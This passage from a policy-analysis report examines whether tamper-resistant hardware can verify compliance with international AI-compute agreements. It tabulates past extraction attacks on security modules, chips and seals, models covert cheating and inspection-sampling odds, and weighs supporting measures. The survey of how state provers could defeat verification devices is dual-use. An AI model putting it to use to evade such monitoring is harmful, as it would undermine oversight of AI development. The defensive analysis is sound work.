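| IBM's later modules | FIPS 140 Level 4 | None published | – | – | – |
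| Luna CA3, card without potting | FIPS 140 Level 3 | Keys exported through an undocumented command | Seven months, simple equipment, Security Officer's authorisation | Only to copy the software from a dead card | Yes |
| SafeNet ProtectServer | FIPS 140 Level 3 | All keys extracted, lasting backdoor | Control of the host computer | No | Yes, until patched |
| PIN terminals with switches, mesh and resin | Visa approval | Card details and PINs tapped | Minutes per terminal, a couple of hundred pounds | Yes | Yes, with a visit to each |
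| Infineon chip in a YubiKey | Common Criteria, high resistance | Private key inferred from emissions | Minutes with the device, a day of computing, €10,000–40,000 | Yes | Yes, one key at a time |
| RP2350 microcontroller | Public prize challenge | Stored bits read with an ion beam | One to two weeks, then one to two days per chip | Yes | Yes, one chip at a time |
| SRAM PUF in a microcontroller | None | Start-up pattern read and cloned | Possession, fault-finding laboratory | Yes | Yes, one chip at a time |
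| Key-generating cover (2019) | None | Small hole repaired, about 28 bits left to guess, no key extracted | Developers' own laboratory | Yes | Unknown |
| Intel and AMD servers | Makers exclude such attacks | Attestation keys extracted | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Yes | Yes, and one key can vouch for unprotected machines |
| 244 designs of seal | Half in critical uses | All defeated without detection | About a minute, a few dollars | Yes | Yes, for cents |

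In most of these cases the attacker needed only the device itself or control of its host computer, and a prover would have both. The exceptions are the 4758 and the Luna CA3, where the attacker also needed a staff member's permissions.

Official evaluation and expert praise were both poor guides to which products would withstand attack. The Level 3 modules, the terminals and the Infineon chip had all passed official evaluation. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance* describes weaknesses in a device that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available".

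Only the IBM 4758's physical protection has survived years of attack by a capable group that was free to publish, and that is one group's experience with one model. IBM designed the 4758 to block funded organisations, the top class of attacker in its own 1991 scheme, according to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*.

A hardware security expert was much more pessimistic, telling Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the security guarantees of every HSM they obtained. Baker and colleagues use "HSM" for a region of a chip that handles only security, so the remark is better evidence about chips than about enclosures and doesn't necessarily contradict the 4758's record. Their example is a highly certified TPM that a graduate student broke with a laptop.

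### Secret keys, truthful reports and visible tampering

A verifier might want an enclosure to keep the signing key secret, to keep the reports truthful, or to make tampering visible afterwards. An enclosure can achieve one of these and fail at another.

The PIN terminals protected their own keys fairly well but not the customer's data. A verification device with a safe key could likewise still sign measurements that the prover had altered, and the verifier cares about the key only because whoever holds it can sign reports.

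A system can produce truthful reports without relying on a single secret. *Tamper Resistance* points out that if a system needs only correct results and continuous service, several servers can do the same work and vote on the answer. The paired computers in the network-tap design use a similar idea. A threshold scheme can also protect the key by splitting it among several devices, so that a thief has to break into more than one.

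Erasing a key protects it but can hide what triggered the erasure, because the disabled module can't sign a record of the event. A YubiKey keeps working normally after the EUCLEAK attack, and damage to its case may be the only sign of tampering. Ordinary seals fail to make tampering visible, which is their only purpose.

### Class breaks and practice

A second attack can take less effort than the first because the devices share a secret, as many pay-TV cards did, or because they share a flaw. *Tamper Resistance* gives two examples of shared flaws. Researchers reverse-engineered remote car keys, which led to class breaks and a notable rise in car theft. Reverse engineering the Mifare contactless card compromised many building locks and transport ticketing systems.

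Giving every device its own key solves the problem of shared secrets. It's cheap, and the pay-TV cases are good evidence that it's necessary. Separate keys don't help much with shared flaws. Each YubiKey has its own key, but the same method works on all of them, so the attacker must repeat it for each one. This may not slow a state down much. At IOActive's estimate of one to two days per RP2350 chip, ten ion-beam machines could read 1,000 chips in 100 to 200 days.

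Designers may also bring back shared keys for practical reasons. AI chips often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender encrypt its traffic with one session key that all its recipients know. They acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one recipient could then read or fake messages from every chip that sends to it. To partly remedy this, they suggest that each sender periodically sign a summary of past messages with a private key it doesn't share.

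The manufacturer's key for signing firmware updates is a shared secret too. Baker and colleagues think a verifier who distrusts the hardware's designer needs a way to revoke keys, so that a stolen key doesn't cause permanent damage. But the verifier has to know about the theft first, and a prover that secretly extracts a key gives the verifier no reason to revoke it.

The prover can also practise on second-hand units, as researchers have done. It might also get samples under the agreement, because the nuclear procedure of opening spare units provides the host with units to experiment on. It could test an attack in private for as long as it liked, and use it on a working device only once the attack was reliable.

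How much this helps depends on how many devices the prover has to alter. Suppose that, after practice, an attack succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise triggers the alarm. If the prover has to alter one verification device, it has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. If it has to alter 100, the chance that every attempt succeeds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and it should expect about five alarms. Spreading the evidence over many devices therefore gives a verifier protection that one very good enclosure can't.

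Designers can limit what an attacker learns by practicing on spare devices. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to authenticate network traffic in which the receiving device checks only a secret, random selection of messages. A prover with a spare device then can't be confident that an altered message that passed in testing will pass again. IBM varies the mesh layout from unit to unit for a similar purpose.

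### The covert adversary

A government that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to hide what it does. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) mathematically defines security against this kind of opponent for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute something from their private data.

Earlier work mostly assumed one of two opponents. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious party may do anything. Protocols that resisted malicious parties were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary may also do anything, but prefers not to get caught. They thought this was realistic in business, politics and diplomacy.

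Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. Honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. If ε is 0.5, a cheat may get away with it up to half the time.

Accepting some risk makes protection much cheaper. In Aumann and Lindell's main protocol, one party prepares *l* scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are honest. Each private input bit is also split into *m* random pieces. The protocol achieves

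ε = (1 − 1/*l*)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ).

With three copies and three pieces, ε is 2/3 × 3/4, or 0.5. With ten of each, it's about 0.9. Kowitt and colleagues' procedure for warhead detectors, in which the host destroys most of the copies and uses the rest, relies on the same principle.

Supporters of the network-tap design conclude that a covert cheater has to stay hidden every time, whereas an openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works. That gives the verifier an advantage, because it can add checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk. Aumann and Lindell are more cautious. They expect cheaters to weigh the risk of detection against the benefits, and don't assume that anyone would give up any benefit, however large, to avoid being caught.

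Whether cheating is worthwhile depends partly on whether a cheat who is caught can keep the gains. Under Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition of security, a cheat who is caught learns nothing, but under a weaker one it gets the other side's data either way, which they compare to letting a bank robber keep the money. Suppose the prover gains *G* by cheating, is caught with probability ε, and loses *C* if caught. If being caught also cancels the gain, cheating is a net loss when ε*C* is greater than (1 − ε)*G*. If the prover keeps the gain, ε*C* has to be greater than *G*. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model would probably keep it, so the second, harder condition seems more realistic for AI.

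### When a malfunction is a plausible excuse

In Aumann and Lindell's idealised model, a trusted party announces which participant cheated. A verifier gets no such announcement and sees only a dead device, a missing signal or a number that doesn't match, any of which could have been caused by a cosmic ray or a flat battery.

If 100,000 enclosures each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the yearly total will usually fall between 80 and 120 by chance. The five alarms from the prover's attack on 100 devices would not stand out. Petrie and Aarne add that a cheat might tamper with only a few devices and report them as lost.

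Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps between treating every fault as cheating, which would soon collapse the agreement, and accepting every excuse, which would leave the prover with little to fear. The verifier would begin by asking for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It could then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, ask for more information than the agreement normally allows, and in extreme cases demand that the prover switch off its AI chips during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a government can't build up a large violation from many small, deniable ones.

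Measuring the normal rate of faults before the agreement starts would help. Some kinds of fault are rare enough to investigate individually. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, and the higher rate was up to about 30 per billion hours of operation. At that rate, 100,000 devices running all year would have about 26 errors. Tamper alarms on new enclosures have no comparable record. Supporters of the network-tap design would also limit faults, partly to protect the prover, because the verifier's equipment could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate faults.

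The covert model stops applying once a government openly leaves the agreement and no longer cares about detection.

### How many devices to inspect

Suppose the prover has altered a fraction *f* of its devices, and an inspector who examines an altered device has a probability *d* of noticing. If the verifier picks *n* devices at random, its chance of detecting at least one alteration is about

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ.

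The table shows the results when the prover has altered 1% of a large number of devices.

| Chance of noticing an altered device (*d*) | Chance of detection with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 78% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 300 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 3,000 |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 30,000 |

The verifier chooses *n* and can make a reasonable guess at the smallest *f* that would matter. It doesn't know *d*, and a state attacker will work hard to lower it. If the prover makes its alterations ten times harder to notice, the verifier needs ten times as many inspections for the same chance of detection. If the prover keeps its gains, deterring it takes a penalty of more than 1.3 times the gain when the chance of detection is 78%, and about seven times the gain when it is 14%.

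There may be too few devices to make up for a low *d*. If the prover has 1,000 devices and has altered ten, inspecting all 1,000 at *d* = 0.05 gives only a 40% chance of detecting any of the alterations. If the whole agreement depends on one verification device, the chance that a single inspection detects an alteration is just *d*.

More inspections also help less if the verifier is unsure whether the inspection method works. Suppose there's a 50% chance that *d* is 0.5, and a 50% chance that the prover has a technique the inspectors can't detect, which makes *d* zero. Putting the average *d* of 0.25 into the formula gives a 99.9% chance of detection after 3,000 inspections. The true chance is 50%, because no number of inspections would find anything if the prover has that technique. A different kind of inspection would be more useful than thousands more of the same kind.

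The verifier can partly measure *d* by having its own specialists alter some devices and mix them into the sample without telling the inspectors. This would catch careless inspection, but it would test only alterations the specialists know how to make. The Los Alamos seal tests suggest that *d* can be close to zero for ordinary seals and ordinary inspectors, but also that it can be raised, since many of the attacks had simple countermeasures.

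### Which supporting measures help

Regular status signals are an easy way to detect that a device has erased its keys. But a prover that has extracted the key can keep sending the signals itself, so continued signals are no evidence that the key is still secret.

Using several devices from different makers gives more protection if their weaknesses are independent. Suppose the prover has a 10% chance of being able to break each of three devices. If the verifier accepts the majority result, the prover needs to break two, and has a 2.8% chance of doing so. If any disagreement triggers an investigation, the prover has to break all three, and the chance falls to 0.1%, though the verifier will also have to investigate more innocent faults. If there is also a 5% chance that all three share a weakness the prover can exploit, the figures rise to 7.7% and 5.1%, and the shared weakness accounts for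 most of the risk.

Shared weaknesses are common in the public record. The Infineon flaw affected both the Feitian card and the YubiKey, and Visa's new commands opened holes in every maker's modules. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using more makers gives a hostile government more chances to get one compromised processor into the system, which it might use for sabotage.

Destructive inspection of randomly chosen devices is probably the best way to raise *d*, since taking a chip apart layer by layer can reveal changes that leave no mark on the case. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by examining a different layer on each of several chips. This works well for checking what a factory delivered, because the copies should be identical. It is slower for detecting tampering in the field, where the prover may have altered only one device and that device has to be examined in full. Governments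 have not used the method on this scale, and the inspecting side would have to convince the prover that a device leaving the prover's building contained none of the prover's data.

Cameras and guards are most useful against attacks that take a long time or require a laboratory. It would be difficult to carry a device to an ion beam and back without appearing on a camera that the verifier trusts. Cameras and guards are less useful against quick attacks like those on the seals and PIN terminals. Baker and colleagues count cameras among a group of supplementary measures that are either narrow in scope or clearly possible to get around.

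A cheating prover also risks being reported by someone who knows about the tampering. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover would need hardware security researchers, and perhaps accomplices in its data centres. Their interviewees estimated there were 100 to 200 such researchers in the US, including graduate students, and at least 200 in Europe. The field is small enough that a verifier could offer most of the leading specialists a way to report a violation. This wouldn't reach specialists a state had trained in secret, and the Walker and Crypto AG cases show how long such secrets can last.

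Scheduled replacement limits how long the prover has to develop an attack on one model. Skorobogatov argues that defences lag several years behind attacks, and the ProASIC3 chip is one example. Replacement is also the only remedy for many hardware flaws. Replacing flawed AI chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Small, separate verification devices would be much cheaper to replace.

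A new model helps only if its maker has changed the vulnerable part. Infineon's flaw, for example, persisted through several generations of chips. Each delivery also gives both governments another chance to interfere with the equipment in transit. But replacement lets the verifier take all the old devices home and dismantle them, which might reveal tampering that its inspectors had missed for years.
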